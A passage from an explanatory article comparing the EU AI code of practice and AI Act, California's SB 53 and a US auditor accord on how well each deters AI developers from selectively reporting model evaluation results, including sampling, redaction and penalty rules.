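| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, published in July 2025 as a way to comply with the AI Act | A detailed report to the EU's AI Office, and a summary to the public where necessary | Under the Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
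| California's SB 53 | Law, in effect since January 2026 | Public summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | $1 million per violation |

Under the accord, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they know the standards, and could choose auditors who take a narrow view of the job.

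The EU code requires more evidence than the other two. Developers that sign it agree to give the AI Office a report on their evaluations of models that could pose large-scale risks. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. Random samples make it harder for a developer to show only the most flattering answers, but they don't reveal tests it left out because it considered them irrelevant.

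The code also generally requires independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe and for developers that can't find anyone qualified. The AI Act itself may be the stronger tool against selective reporting. It lets the European Commission request information from developers and fine them for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the Commission asked for every run of a particular test, a developer that left some out could be fined. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can impose these fines.

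SB 53's main reporting duties apply to companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and state how far outside evaluators took part. The summary need not list every run. Developers may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger the public, much as STREAM allows, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the published one.

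The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, or about how the developer manages that risk. The word "misleading" could cover some selective reporting. Suppose a developer tested a model twenty times for dangerous answers about weapons, published only the one run that had none, and called the model safe. That statement might break the law even if every published number were accurate.

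But the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer could argue that it sincerely believed the other nineteen runs were faulty. The ban also doesn't cover ordinary product claims, such as a company publishing its best coding score, although false advertising laws might.

Only California's attorney general can seek the penalty. For any company large enough to face it, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, so a single fine would do little harm, though the publicity might do more. But the attorney general first has to learn that the other nineteen runs exist, and SB 53 gives outsiders no right to see the logs. It does protect employees who report serious risks, and an employee who saw the runs may be the person most likely to reveal them. The US law on trial results shows that even a long public list of missing results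 may not lead to any fines.
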